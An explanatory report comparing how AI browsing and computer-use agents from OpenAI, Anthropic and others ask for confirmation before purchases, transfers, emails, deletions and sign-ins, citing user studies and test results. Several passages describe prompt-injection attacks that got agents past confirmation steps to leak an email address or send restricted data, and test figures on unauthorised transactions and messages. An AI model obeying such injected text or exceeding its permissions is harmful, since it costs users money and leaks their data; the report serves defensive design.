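Anthropic has not applied the change consistently across its help pages. Someone who read only the safety page would reasonably conclude that Claude can buy things. The page's list of things Claude may not do includes stock trading, bypassing CAPTCHAs, entering sensitive data and scraping facial images, but not purchases, and the page says users remain responsible for any purchases or financial transactions Claude makes for them.

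### Bank transfers and trades

In 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent asked the user before completing a purchase, but OpenAI trained it to refuse financial account transfers, which the company described as having "elevated consequences". The agent was also supposed to refuse gambling and transactions in regulated goods.

Treating transfers more strictly than purchases makes sense even when the amounts are the same. A buyer gets something for the money and can often return the purchase or dispute the card payment. Money sent to a stranger's bank account is much harder to recover. This makes transfers a better target for attackers, who also don't need to set up a shop or find a buyer for stolen goods.

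It is unclear whether OpenAI's current agents still refuse transfers. In its help pages for the cloud browser and the desktop app, OpenAI requires confirmation for payments and purchases but doesn't mention transfers, saying only that ChatGPT may restrict some actions. Under OpenAI's developer guidance, an agent can confirm a financial transaction after asking, which, taken literally, would include a transfer. But OpenAI wrote that guidance for other companies' agents and may keep stricter rules for its own.

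In May 2026 OpenAI let users link their bank accounts to ChatGPT. Gulf News' *Users can track spending, subscriptions and investments inside ChatGPT* reported that ChatGPT could view balances, transactions and debts through the link but could not execute transactions or see full account numbers. These limits suggest that OpenAI was still wary of letting a model move money. However, they apply only to the link and don't show what an agent would do after the user signed it in to the bank's website.

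In July 2026 it hardly mattered which rule applied to transfers, because the cloud browser could not sign in to a bank. Now it can, so OpenAI should say which rule applies. A tester could ask for a $1 transfer between two of their own accounts, but one refusal wouldn't prove much, because a model can refuse a request once and carry it out another time.

Anthropic is more explicit, prohibiting Claude from making financial transactions and executing trades. It also prohibits Claude from giving investment advice, even though advice changes nothing outside the session. Financial advice is regulated in many countries, so this rule probably has more to do with the law than with the risk of the agent taking a wrong action.

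### Refusals that protect other people

Some refusals are meant to protect people other than the user, who could be harmed even if the user consented. Operator declined to decide on someone's job application. ChatGPT agent was supposed to refuse to make high-stakes decisions about housing, employment or credit based on highly sensitive personal data, or to research matters that people would expect to stay private. Anthropic's rule against scraping facial images is another example.

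CAPTCHAs protect websites by checking that a person is present. OpenAI had Operator hand them to the user and now lets developers' agents solve them after asking the user. Claude is not allowed to bypass them, and at launch the cloud browser might stop the whole task when it met one. Handing the CAPTCHA to the user seems the most defensible choice, since an agent that solves it with the user's approval still bypasses the website's check.

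### Emails and posts

Since Operator, OpenAI has required its agents to ask for confirmation before sending messages on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* gives the clearest current version of this rule. Site tools are functions that a website offers directly to agents, and the same confirmation requirements apply to them as to other browser tasks. Those requirements cover messages, purchases, deletions, permission changes and sharing personal information.

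Anthropic's current rule is looser. Publishing needed approval in the pilot, but the current permissions guide doesn't list sending or posting among the actions that are prohibited or need explicit permission. Whether Claude asks before sending an email depends on the user's settings. If the user has chosen to approve every action, Claude asks first. If Claude reviews its own actions, it may send the email without asking. Anthropic advises users to watch closely or go back to approving actions themselves when the work involves "money, messages sent as you, important files".

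Anthropic is therefore stricter than OpenAI about money and more permissive about messages. This is hard to justify on grounds of reversibility, because a shop will usually take back a mistaken purchase, but a sender can't take back an email that someone has already read. The serious errors in OpenAI's first test of Operator included sending an email to the wrong recipient.

On the other hand, people send far more messages than orders, so confirming each one would soon become tiresome. Claude's own review might also catch an email unrelated to the request, but it is less likely to catch one sent to the wrong Anna, because the user did ask for a message to someone called Anna.

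Mistral has a broader rule for Work, an agent that acts in connected tools such as Gmail and Outlook. According to the company's *Safety and approvals*, Work asks before any action that creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes something. Nobody has to judge how serious an action is, but creating a harmless draft may need the same approval as sending it.

Such a rule is easier to apply in a connected tool than on a web page. A mail service typically has separate commands for reading and sending messages, so a program can tell them apart. On a web page, clicking "Submit" might run a search or send a job application, and the agent has to work out which.

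### Personal data and log-ins

Before ChatGPT shares sensitive information from the desktop app, it has to explain what it will share, where the information will go and why. The user has to confirm, even if they have already approved the website or the task. This looks stricter than OpenAI's developer guidance, under which consent in the original request can be enough. The two rules are consistent if approving a task doesn't count as approving a particular use of data. In that case, "book me a hotel" wouldn't let the agent type in a phone number, but "book me a hotel and give them my mobile number" might. OpenAI doesn't say whether its own agent accepts the second request as consent.

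Anthropic requires Claude to get explicit permission before entering "potentially sensitive information" into a website and bars it from handling sensitive credit card or ID data at all. On a hotel's booking form, Claude could presumably fill in a home address after asking but would have to leave the passport number to the user. Anthropic's safety page is less clear, because it lists entering sensitive information among the actions Claude asks about and later lists "Inputting sensitive data" among those it may not take. The prohibition may cover only cards, identity documents and passwords, but the page doesn't specify this.

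Both companies try to keep passwords away from the model. With Operator and ChatGPT agent, the user took over the browser and typed the password there. ChatGPT's cloud browser now shows a secure sign-in form after a separate model checks the request and the destination for signs of phishing. The user can inspect the site's address and a preview of the form, and what they enter goes straight to the remote browser. Notebookcheck noted that the change was abrupt, since OpenAI's documentation had said shortly before that the cloud browser would not sign in anywhere.

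Claude in Chrome works with the user's existing log-ins, so it often doesn't need to enter a password. When it does, it can request the log-in from the password manager 1Password, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*. The user approves each request with a fingerprint or another biometric check, and 1Password fills in the password without showing it to Claude. The feature is in beta on macOS.

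These methods protect the password, but they don't restrict what the agent does once the user is signed in. It can still forward the user's Gmail messages, for example. OpenAI's cloud browser also stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires, so an agent given access on Monday for a task involving only a utility bill could still have that access on Thursday. Confirmations for individual actions therefore have to address the risk that remains after sign-in.

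OpenAI and Anthropic agree most closely on changes to permissions. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI classed editing permissions, such as those on a cloud document, as a critical action, alongside financial transactions. ChatGPT still asks before changing account permissions. Claude must have explicit permission before it changes permission settings or grants authorisations, such as letting a new app read the user's calendar. One such change can give a stranger access for months without the user noticing.

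Anthropic prohibits Claude from creating new accounts, while OpenAI's agent asks for confirmation if an action creates an account commitment. Anthropic gives no separate reason for this ban. The rule may protect websites as much as users, because signing up usually means accepting a contract and automated sign-ups are useful to spammers.

### Deletions

Operator asked before it deleted emails or calendar events, and ChatGPT still asks before deleting data. In August 2026, Anthropic did not let Claude permanently delete anything, including emails, files and messages, or empty the trash. By November, Anthropic allowed permanent deletions with the user's explicit permission.

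Anthropic doesn't explain the change, but the earlier rule must have been a nuisance, because clearing out a mailbox is one of the more obvious jobs for a browsing agent. Anthropic had also seen the risk in the test where a fake security email led Claude to delete a user's messages. The new rule still guards against that, as long as the agent asks for confirmation.

It is unclear whether "permanent" deletion includes moving an email to the trash. Most mail services move deleted messages to a trash folder, from which the user can recover them. Anthropic's examples of permanent deletion include deleting emails as well as emptying the trash, so Claude may ask before doing either. A sensible reading would require permission only for emptying the trash and let Claude move a message there without asking if the user wanted that, but Anthropic's wording doesn't clearly allow it.

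### Blocked sites and allowed sites

A developer can also block an agent from a category of websites. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic blocked sites with financial services, adult content or pirated content. It now blocks only those with adult or pirated content, and Claude asks for permission before it opens a financial site. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT agent from certain sites associated with harmful or illegal activities that its usage policies prohibit. The blocklist also applied to connected data sources, so that the agent couldn't reach the same material through them.

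Anthropic has thus replaced a rule about which sites Claude may open with one about what it may do on them. In the pilot, Claude couldn't open a bank's website, even to find last month's electricity payment. Now it can look for the payment if the user agrees, but it may not make a payment. The new rule is more useful, and it also covers purchases, which can happen on almost any site. But it is harder to apply, because the agent has to understand what a button does to recognise a purchase, whereas software can simply check a web address against a list. Lists also have gaps, and Anthropic admits that it has probably missed some of the sites in its blocked categories and asks users to report them.

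For sites outside the blocked categories, ChatGPT asks by default before its cloud browser opens a new one. Users can instead have ChatGPT review the address and ask only if it seems unsafe, or they can allow all of these sites, which OpenAI doesn't recommend. These settings control only access to websites, and consequential actions still need a separate confirmation, as MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* also explains.

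Anthropic's "Always allow actions on this site" option lets Claude take most actions on a site without asking again, whereas allowing a site in ChatGPT only lets the agent open it. Claude still has to ask before downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information or granting an authorisation, and its other rules on explicit permission and prohibited actions are supposed to apply as well. Sending a message isn't among the exceptions, so a user who chooses this option for a webmail site may have agreed to every email Claude sends from there.

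On the desktop, Codex asks for permission by app instead of by website. It asks before using an app for the first time, and the user can choose to allow that app permanently. OpenAI says that Codex "may also ask" before sensitive or disruptive actions. This is a much weaker promise than OpenAI makes for its browsers, and users can't tell from it which actions Codex will ask about.

### "Regardless of your permission mode"

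Two rules in Anthropic's permissions guide don't fit together well. Anthropic says that in Claude in Chrome's "Skip all approvals" mode, Claude doesn't pause to ask and nothing checks its actions automatically. But on the same page, Anthropic says that Claude needs explicit permission for permanent deletions, changes to permission settings, new authorisations and potentially sensitive information "regardless of your permission mode".

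Suppose a user in this mode asks Claude to tidy up their online storage, and Claude decides that it should permanently delete an old folder. Users are promised no pauses in this mode, but Claude would have to pause before deleting the folder to get the explicit permission that Anthropic requires in every mode.

The two rules are compatible if explicit permission can come from the original request. A user who writes "permanently delete the folder called Old Invoices" would then have given permission, and Claude could delete it without asking again. "Tidy up my storage" doesn't explicitly permit deletion, so Claude would have to leave the folder alone and mention it at the end. This would be a reasonable policy, close to OpenAI's idea of pre-approval, but Anthropic doesn't describe it. It's also possible that Anthropic added the newer modes without revising the older lists.

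The prohibited actions don't raise this problem, because Claude can refuse to make a purchase without asking anyone. But if nothing checks Claude's actions when approvals are skipped, the ban may depend entirely on the model recognising a purchase and declining to make it. Anthropic says on its safety page that a classifier checks every action before it runs, but later says that the screening runs in the mode where Claude approves its own actions. This leaves it unclear whether the classifier also runs when approvals are skipped. Until Anthropic clarifies this, the cautious assumption for someone deciding whether to let Claude work unattended on a site with a stored card is that it doesn't.

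## When to pause, what to show and when to hand over control

When a policy requires consent before an order, the developer still has to decide when the agent asks. It can ask before it starts, at the checkout or somewhere in between. The question also has to give the user enough information to decide, and the agent should leave some steps to the user altogether.

### Asking just before the risky step

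OpenAI tells developers to have the agent make as much safe progress as it can and ask for confirmation immediately before the next risky action, not at the start of the task. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide to prompting its current models, gives similar advice: "The user should be approving a concrete, reviewable result." An agent told to buy shoes, for example, can't show the user the total at the start, but at the checkout it can show the exact pair, the delivery charge and the arrival date.

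Sensitive data is the exception because OpenAI counts typing it into a form as sending it. The agent therefore has to ask before it fills in the form, even if placing the order is still several pages away. The same applies to opening a web address that contains the data, since the site receives the address when the agent requests the page.

The disadvantage of asking late is that the user may have stopped paying attention. In OpenAI's simulations of OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the desktop test mentioned earlier, GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task. Someone who has stepped away by then will return to an unfinished order and perhaps several questions in a row.

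Grouping helps with the second problem. OpenAI lets the agent combine several risky actions into one question only if they are all imminent and well defined. The agent can ask once before deleting three files, but it should ask separately about placing an order and emailing the receipt, because the receipt doesn't exist until the shop has accepted the order.

If a single reply from the model contains both the click that selects some emails and the click that deletes them, the harness should run the first and ask the user before running the second. If the user declines, the developer has to tell the model which click ran and which didn't. Otherwise the model might continue as if the emails were gone, or leave them selected, so that a later keystroke deletes them.

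OpenAI's two guides partly conflict on when an agent should ask for confirmation. A prompt in *Using GPT-6* tells the model that it needs no permission for anything "strongly implied from the task instruction" and shouldn't introduce approval flows because of hypothetical risks. The computer-use guidance requires confirmation for a deletion even if the user explicitly asked for it, and the question has to explain the risk. The prompt is meant to prevent needless pauses, which is reasonable for coding. A developer who copies both into a shopping agent should specify that the stricter rule applies to orders, messages and deletions.

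### Approving a plan before work starts

With plan approval, the agent asks for confirmation before it starts work. In the classic side panel of Claude in Chrome, when the user has chosen to approve actions manually, Claude first writes a plan listing the websites it will use and the approach it will follow. The user can click "Approve plan", or click "Make changes" and prompt Claude again. After approval, Claude works within the plan on its own, but it still asks before using an unlisted website, departing from the plan, downloading a file or entering sensitive information.

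A plan helps users catch misunderstandings early. If the user wanted shoes from the manufacturer and the plan lists a marketplace, they can correct it before Claude starts work. A confirmation at the checkout might reveal the same mistake, but only after Claude has spent half an hour on the wrong site. However, a plan can't include details Claude hasn't found out yet, such as the final price or which messages a search will return. A user who approves "email the receipt to accounts" hasn't seen which address Claude will choose.

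By August 2026, Anthropic was replacing the classic panel with one based on its Cowork agent. Max and Team subscribers already had the new panel, and Pro subscribers were due to get it within weeks. Anthropic says that Claude doesn't make a plan for the user to approve in the new panel, though it may ask a question or two to clarify the request. In manual mode, Claude then asks before each action, and the user can allow that action once, allow everything on the website or refuse. But the panel starts in automatic mode, in which Claude reviews its own actions, so many users will see neither a plan nor a question before each step.

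Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, asks users to approve both its plan and any later action that seems hard to reverse. Users can edit the plan before accepting it. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe testing the prototype with 12 people. Seven participants changed plans before the agent started, usually to add their own preferences. Three found it excessive to have to approve a plan after requesting a change to it.

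The participants were less keen on some of the later questions. Six thought the agent didn't need approval to add an item to a shopping cart, while four wanted it to ask before payments. This broadly supports OpenAI's choice to wait until the order before asking. But the sessions lasted only an hour, and *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which seems to draw on the same sessions, describes the participants as employees of a large tech firm. They probably understood the agent better than most shoppers would.

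Asking users to set general rules in advance can go wrong in a different way. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. A second group answered only when a model passed an action on to them. A third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

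Setting rules reduced the average number of questions from 18.0 to 10.9, but participants who set rules blocked 40% of the unrequested actions, while those who decided on everything blocked 60%. The gap was 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32) after Yan adjusted for differences between participants and actions.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most rules left the decision until the agent wanted to act. When the agent then asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time, against 40% in the group that saw every action. Perhaps people who had written rules felt that the system was already protecting them. The comparison is imperfect because Yan recruited some participants only for the third group and nobody's real money was at stake. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will answer more carefully if they are asked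 fewer questions.

### Checking partway through

A developer can also have the agent stop partway through a task so the user can check that it is on the right track. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared this with a single check at the end. In the study, 48 participants recruited from a university community supervised a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Each participant tried both arrangements on all three kinds of task.

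Intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 participants preferred them. The checks cut the time by about 29% when the agent's error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

All the trials in this comparison contained an error. Zhou and colleagues included one error-free trial per person, but only so that participants wouldn't expect a mistake every time. In a task that the agent gets right, extra checks can only add time, so the average saving in ordinary use would be smaller than 13.5% and could be negative.

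The researchers placed the checks with a model that weighs the time spent on them against the time spent finding and redoing mistakes. A simplified version shows why the agent's accuracy matters so much. Suppose the agent gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake spoils every later step until the user finds it. After n steps without a check, the expected number of steps to redo is:

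n − (p + p² + … + pⁿ)

For the shopping task, the researchers assumed eight steps of 20 seconds each and an accuracy of 87.5% per step. With one check at the end, the agent would redo 3.4 steps on average, which takes 68 seconds. An extra check after the fourth step reduces this to 2.2 steps, or 44 seconds, if the agent gets the steps right the second time. The extra check is therefore worthwhile if it takes the user less than about 24 seconds. At 99% accuracy, it saves only three seconds, which is barely enough time for the user to read the question.

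Long tasks still need some checks, because an agent with 99% accuracy per step makes at least one mistake in about 63% of 100-step tasks. If the agent is buying shoes, for example, an early check after it has chosen a shop and a pair seems sensible, especially if half an hour of work remains.

These checks serve a different purpose from a confirmation. In the experiment, a mistake only wasted time, and the shopping task involved filling a cart, not paying. Even when an agent is accurate enough that checking its work is inefficient, a developer should still have it ask before placing an order. Zhou and colleagues suggest studying checks that are mandatory for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

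### What the question should contain

When an agent asks for confirmation, OpenAI requires it to explain the action, the risk and how it will apply the data or change. If the action shares sensitive data, the agent must also say what data it will share, who will receive it and why.

The two examples OpenAI published with Operator fall somewhat short of this later standard. Before sending the password-reset email, Operator named the recipient and the purpose and asked, "Would you like me to send it?" It didn't mention a risk, but the draft was open on the screen, so the user could check the text and the address, which is probably enough for an ordinary email.

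The question Operator asks before bulk-deleting emails labelled "GitHub Notifications" is weaker. OpenAI describes the accompanying screenshot as showing GitHub notifications and an email about a team meeting, with two messages selected. The user can't tell from the question how many emails Operator will delete, whether the meeting email is one of them or whether deleted emails can be recovered. A better version would be: "Move these two GitHub notifications to the trash? You can restore them from there."

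*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents that work on files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the user's files. A user who approves a command that runs a setup script also approves everything in the script, which may be hundreds of lines long.

Even a clear description of the next action may not show the user what is wrong with it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note make the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, and only the earlier steps show that the file contains data the user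 prohibited the agent from sending.

In the experiment, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about such requests, half of which were unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four prompts, so each prompt was used for 120 decisions about unsafe requests and 120 about legitimate ones.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
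| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The same, plus the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice case, the last prompt quoted the user's original restriction and stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. It also linked that statement to the recorded steps, so the user could check it.

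Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The effect of organising those facts better is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the adjusted 7.9-point difference between the last two prompts ran from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. In real use, unsafe requests would be much rarer than one in two, and people would probably look less carefully.

The better prompts take roughly twice as long to answer as the short description. The extra time seems worthwhile before placing an order or messaging an outsider, but not before every click. Even with the best prompt, participants approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

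Hossain and colleagues also recommend taking the details from a record of the actual tool call, not from the agent's description of it. The description can be wrong, as when Operator repeated an email's false claim in its question about the survey.

Users may also need an answer between yes and no. Four of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI asked for a third option when the agent requested approval. If an agent is about to order the right shoes with the wrong delivery date, for example, the user can't explain what to fix by answering "no". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two mechanisms in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents. One asks for simple approval, and the other returns control so that a person can change the details or add context before the action runs.

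### How a takeover works

Operator handed control to the user at steps such as log-ins and card forms, and took no screenshots until the user gave control back. It then continued from the page the user had left open.

Once the user hands back control, the agent can see the page again. Its next screenshot will show whatever is still there, including any card number or one-time code that the site displays in full, so the user should finish the sensitive step first. The agent also has to work out what the user did. Magentic-UI's interface reminds users to tell the agent about any changes they made.

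Users can also take over without being asked, for example when they see the agent choose the wrong hotel. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) points out that the developer then has to decide what happens to an action already in progress. The agent could abort it, finish the current step or try to undo it, but none of these options can retrieve an email that has already been sent.

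Current products still use takeovers, though in a narrower form. ChatGPT's secure sign-in form now replaces some of them, and Anthropic's ban on purchases has much the same effect as a takeover at every checkout.

### How watch mode works

In watch mode the agent keeps control and still sees everything on the page. When the user left a sensitive site or went inactive, Operator paused and showed a warning that the site handled sensitive data. The user could choose "Keep paused" or "Monitor task", and work resumed only after the user returned to the page.

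ChatGPT agent used a broader version of watch mode. Once the agent entered a sensitive context, such as a signed-in email or bank account, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the task, even on harmless sites. This is inconvenient, but by then the agent may have read private messages that a later page could trick it into revealing. OpenAI said at launch that it might revisit the rule.

OpenAI now seems to rely on watch mode much less. Its developer guidance contains no rule about pausing when the user looks away. In its GPT-6 Astra announcement, OpenAI lists automatic review and the confirmation policy as the additional protections that users of Codex and ChatGPT Work normally have. OpenAI still advises Codex users to stay present for sensitive settings, but this advice doesn't make the agent stop when they leave.

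There are good reasons to prefer other safeguards to watch mode. Watch mode can detect that a page is open and the user is active, but not whether they are paying attention. Having to watch also removes much of the benefit of using an agent. One Magentic-UI participant said that watching the whole time "defeats the whole purpose".

Requiring users to keep the page open works particularly badly for blind users, who may be present and active without being able to follow the agent's clicks. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Morae* that most agents are designed on the assumption that users can see what the agent is doing. A spoken question before each consequential action would protect blind users better.

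### Questions that don't stop the work

In Codex, GPT-6 Astra can ask a question and continue with any work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, OpenAI says that Astra makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits for the user on consequential decisions. For example, an agent preparing an expense report could ask which project to charge and keep sorting receipts while it waits. It could provisionally pick the most likely project, but it shouldn't submit the report until the user approves it.

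This suits questions about preferences, which often arise long before a consequential action. In a field study by Peng and colleagues, four blind or low-vision people used a browsing agent for a week. About 13% of their feasible requests led to several equally suitable options, and the agent picked one itself. One participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water and never learned that other flavours cost the same. The researchers then built Morae, an agent that pauses at such choices. In a test with 10 blind and low-vision users, Morae helped them complete more tasks and choose products closer to their preferences than Operator did.

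Morae stops and waits for the user, but a choice of flavour rarely needs to stop the whole task. An agent could ask, put the most likely option in the cart and leave the user time to change it before it places the order. The final confirmation would have to show which option the agent had assumed.

Asking the user for help can improve results even when an agent does it rarely. On 162 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants, Magentic-UI completed 30.3% alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had extra information about each task. The agent asked this user for help in only 10% of tasks. But the simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, when the agent had none, so not all of the improvement came from the agent's questions.

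Asynchronous questions can also produce stale answers. A user might approve a $94 order at noon and return to find that the agent placed it at two o'clock for $119. Immediately before acting, the agent should compare the page with what the user approved and ask again if anything important has changed. Hossain and colleagues recommend the same check whenever the details change after review.

### A shoe order, pause by pause

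Suppose a user asks an agent: "Sign in to the running shop and order the black trail shoes in size 9, under $100, with my saved card and home address. Email the receipt to accounts at work, and delete my old order emails from the shop." Under OpenAI's developer guidance, the agent could handle this as follows.

The agent starts without asking the user anything. The user has allowed it to sign in, although they may have to type the password themselves. The shop sells the shoes in two widths, so the agent asks which one the user wants and continues with the standard width for now. It can enter the home address because the user approved that specific use.

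The checkout form also requires a phone number, which the request didn't mention. The agent must not guess one or take it from an old email without permission. It asks: "The shop requires a phone number for the courier. May I enter the one in your account profile?" The agent wouldn't need to pause here if the user had included the number in the request.

The agent pauses again just before placing the order and asks, "Should I order the black trail shoes in size 9, standard width, for $94 including $5 delivery? They would go to your home address, and I would use your saved card. The shop charges for returns." The user can now check the width the agent assumed and see that the total is within the limit.

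After the receipt arrives, the agent drafts the email and asks whether to send it. When it asks, it should show the recipient's full email address, since the user may have more than one contact called "accounts". It should also mention that the receipt includes the user's home address, which their employer may not need. If the agent made the attachment from the shop's order history, the file might list other purchases, and the agent would have to mention those as well.

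The deletion needs the most care because "old" is vague. A search for emails from the shop will also find today's receipt and perhaps an order the user is still waiting for. The agent could ask for a cut-off date while it waits for the receipt. It could then select the messages and ask, "Move 23 order emails from before June to the trash? This leaves today's receipt and one open return."

Once the draft is ready and the agent has selected the old emails, both actions are well defined, so OpenAI's rule would let the agent ask about both in one question. Separate answers would still be better, because a user who notices the wrong recipient should be able to stop the email without also rejecting the deletion.

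The same request would have led to different pauses in other products:

| Step | Operator, January 2025 | OpenAI's current developer guidance | Claude's classic panel in manual mode, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting work | No question | No question | User approves a plan |
| Signing in to the shop | Takeover | No question if the request allows it | Uses the existing log-in |
| Entering the address or card details | Takeover for card details | No question if the request approves this use | Asks about the address; may not enter sensitive card data |
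| Placing the order | Confirmation | Confirmation | User places the order |
| Emailing the receipt | Confirmation, in watch mode | Confirmation | Probably covered by the plan, but asks before downloading the receipt |
| Deleting the old emails | Confirmation, in watch mode | Confirmation | Refuses permanent deletion |

Claude's user has to do the most work at the checkout and in the mailbox, but may not get to check the email to their employer before Claude sends it. Because the receipt contains a home address, Claude might treat attaching it as entering sensitive information and ask first. The user can't tell from the plan whether it will.

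## Where the confirmation rule is enforced

Either the model or the harness can pause an agent at checkout to ask for confirmation, and the user sees the same question either way. But a model that misreads the page or follows a hostile instruction may skip the question. A harness that holds every order for confirmation will still hold the order in that case, as long as it detects that the action is an order.

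Developers can put the rule in five places, and most products combine several of them.

| Where the rule is | Who can change it | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training | The model's maker, by training it again | The model notices that the action needs a question |
| The system message | The company that runs the platform, by editing text | The model applies the written rule to this action and follows it |
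| The developer's instructions | The developer, by editing text | The same, and the platform's own rule must allow it |
| A separate checking model | Whoever runs the check | The checker notices the risk, and the harness obeys its verdict |
| The application code | The developer | The code can identify the action, and the agent has no other way to perform it |

### Training and the prompt in Operator

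Before GPT-5.4, OpenAI trained a single confirmation policy into the model. When it replaced Operator's first model with one based on o3 in May 2025, it used safety datasets designed to teach the new model its "decision boundaries on confirmations and refusals" (OpenAI, 2025). A model trained this way can apply what it learned to websites OpenAI didn't anticipate. But developers can't read or change the boundary, and OpenAI has to retrain the model to change it. The version for developers stayed on the older model, so they didn't get any changes from the new training.

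Operator's system prompt also required confirmation before any final step with external side effects. An outside observer could not tell whether a particular pause came from the training or the prompt.

Willison (2025), in *3 posts tagged “openai-operator”*, describes an attack that got past both. Operator usually asked before submitting a form. Rehberger, the researcher who had extracted the prompt, avoided that question by using a page with no submit button, which sent text to a server as it was typed into a box. A GitHub issue he had written led Operator to copy a private email address from a signed-in Hacker News account and type it into the box. OpenAI's current rule that typing counts as sending covers this case, but only if the model applies it.

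### The change with GPT-5.4

In March 2026, OpenAI began training its model, GPT-5.4, to follow written policies instead of one fixed policy. A platform policy covers high-risk actions, and each developer can add a confirmation policy in the developer message, the part of the input reserved for the developer's instructions. In ChatGPT and the service for developers, OpenAI now supplies the confirmation policy in the system message.

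This depends on what OpenAI calls the instruction hierarchy, in which the platform's instructions outrank the developer's, and the developer's outrank the user's. A company testing its own web shop could therefore tell the agent to place test orders without asking for confirmation, while a law firm could require confirmation before the agent sends anything to a client. Under the old arrangement, both would have started from the same trained behaviour.

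OpenAI gives three reasons for the change: it can quickly update the platform policy if it finds a problem, developers can customise their own policies, and users might eventually be able to customise theirs, for example to make the agent stricter in some areas. The change doesn't seem to have made the model less reliable at asking for confirmation, since GPT-5.4 did about as well as its predecessors in OpenAI's test of confirmations.

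Quick policy updates have already helped OpenAI reduce problems with dots, the always-on agents it launched in September 2026. Each dot has a cloud computer and browser and runs on GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company wrote a custom confirmation policy for dots and had testers attack them by posing as coworkers, marketplace websites and other agents. The testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI edited the policy and tested again. The new wording mitigated the problems in the scenarios OpenAI tested, including one in which the user had told the dot never to ask permission. OpenAI still knew of vulnerabilities at launch, though it said that attackers typically needed a lot of preparation and either a very permissive user or advanced techniques to exploit them.

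OpenAI also gave the policy a higher priority in dots than in Codex. The same wording can therefore affect the same model differently in two products, so a developer who copies a policy from one harness to another should test it again.

### What developers can write

OpenAI presents custom policies as a way for developers to match the model's caution to their own risk tolerance, and it publishes text they can adapt. A sample in *Using GPT-5.4* has the model proceed without asking when the user's intent is clear and the next step is reversible and low-risk. The model should ask if the step is irreversible, if it has external side effects such as sending or purchasing, if it requires sensitive information the model lacks, or if it depends on a user choice that would materially change the outcome.

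This is much shorter than the lists in OpenAI's computer-use guidance, and it leaves more to the model, which has to decide whether a step is reversible. The model therefore still needs trained judgement to apply a written policy. To follow "Always ask before deleting", for example, it has to recognise that a button labelled "Clean up" deletes files.

In its account of the change, OpenAI doesn't list the actions that the platform policy treats as high-risk. A developer who writes "orders under $20 need no confirmation" can't be sure the model will comply, because the platform policy may still require confirmation. The developer can only find out by testing, and the result could change whenever OpenAI edits its policy.

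### How much the written policy adds

OpenAI tested its models on workplace tasks with and without the confirmation policy in their instructions. The tasks involved email, messaging, web browsing and sales software. OpenAI made them difficult by including ambiguous requests and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. The percentages show how often the model caused an outcome it shouldn't have.

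| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The written policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths. Astra was already careful without the policy, presumably because OpenAI had trained Astra to take care with consequential actions as well as to follow the policy. Astra's data leaks rose by 0.2 points with the policy, which is too small a change to mean much.

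Even when given the policy, Astra made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 4.3%. The tests were harder than ordinary work, so users should see far fewer. But someone responsible for a company's payments would want a stronger safeguard than a paragraph of instructions.

A written rule is also vulnerable to prompt injection. In a test by OpenAI and the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 injection attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra, down from 27.0% for Sol. The test covered coding and other tools as well as computer use.

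### Whether users can set their own policy

When OpenAI released GPT-5.4, it said it could now let users customise the policy but wasn't launching this yet. Users have since gained more settings, but these are presets and don't let them write their own policy.

For connected apps, such as a mailbox linked to ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels:

- Always ask, even before reading
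- Allow reading, but ask before changes
- Allow low-risk actions
- Allow all supported actions

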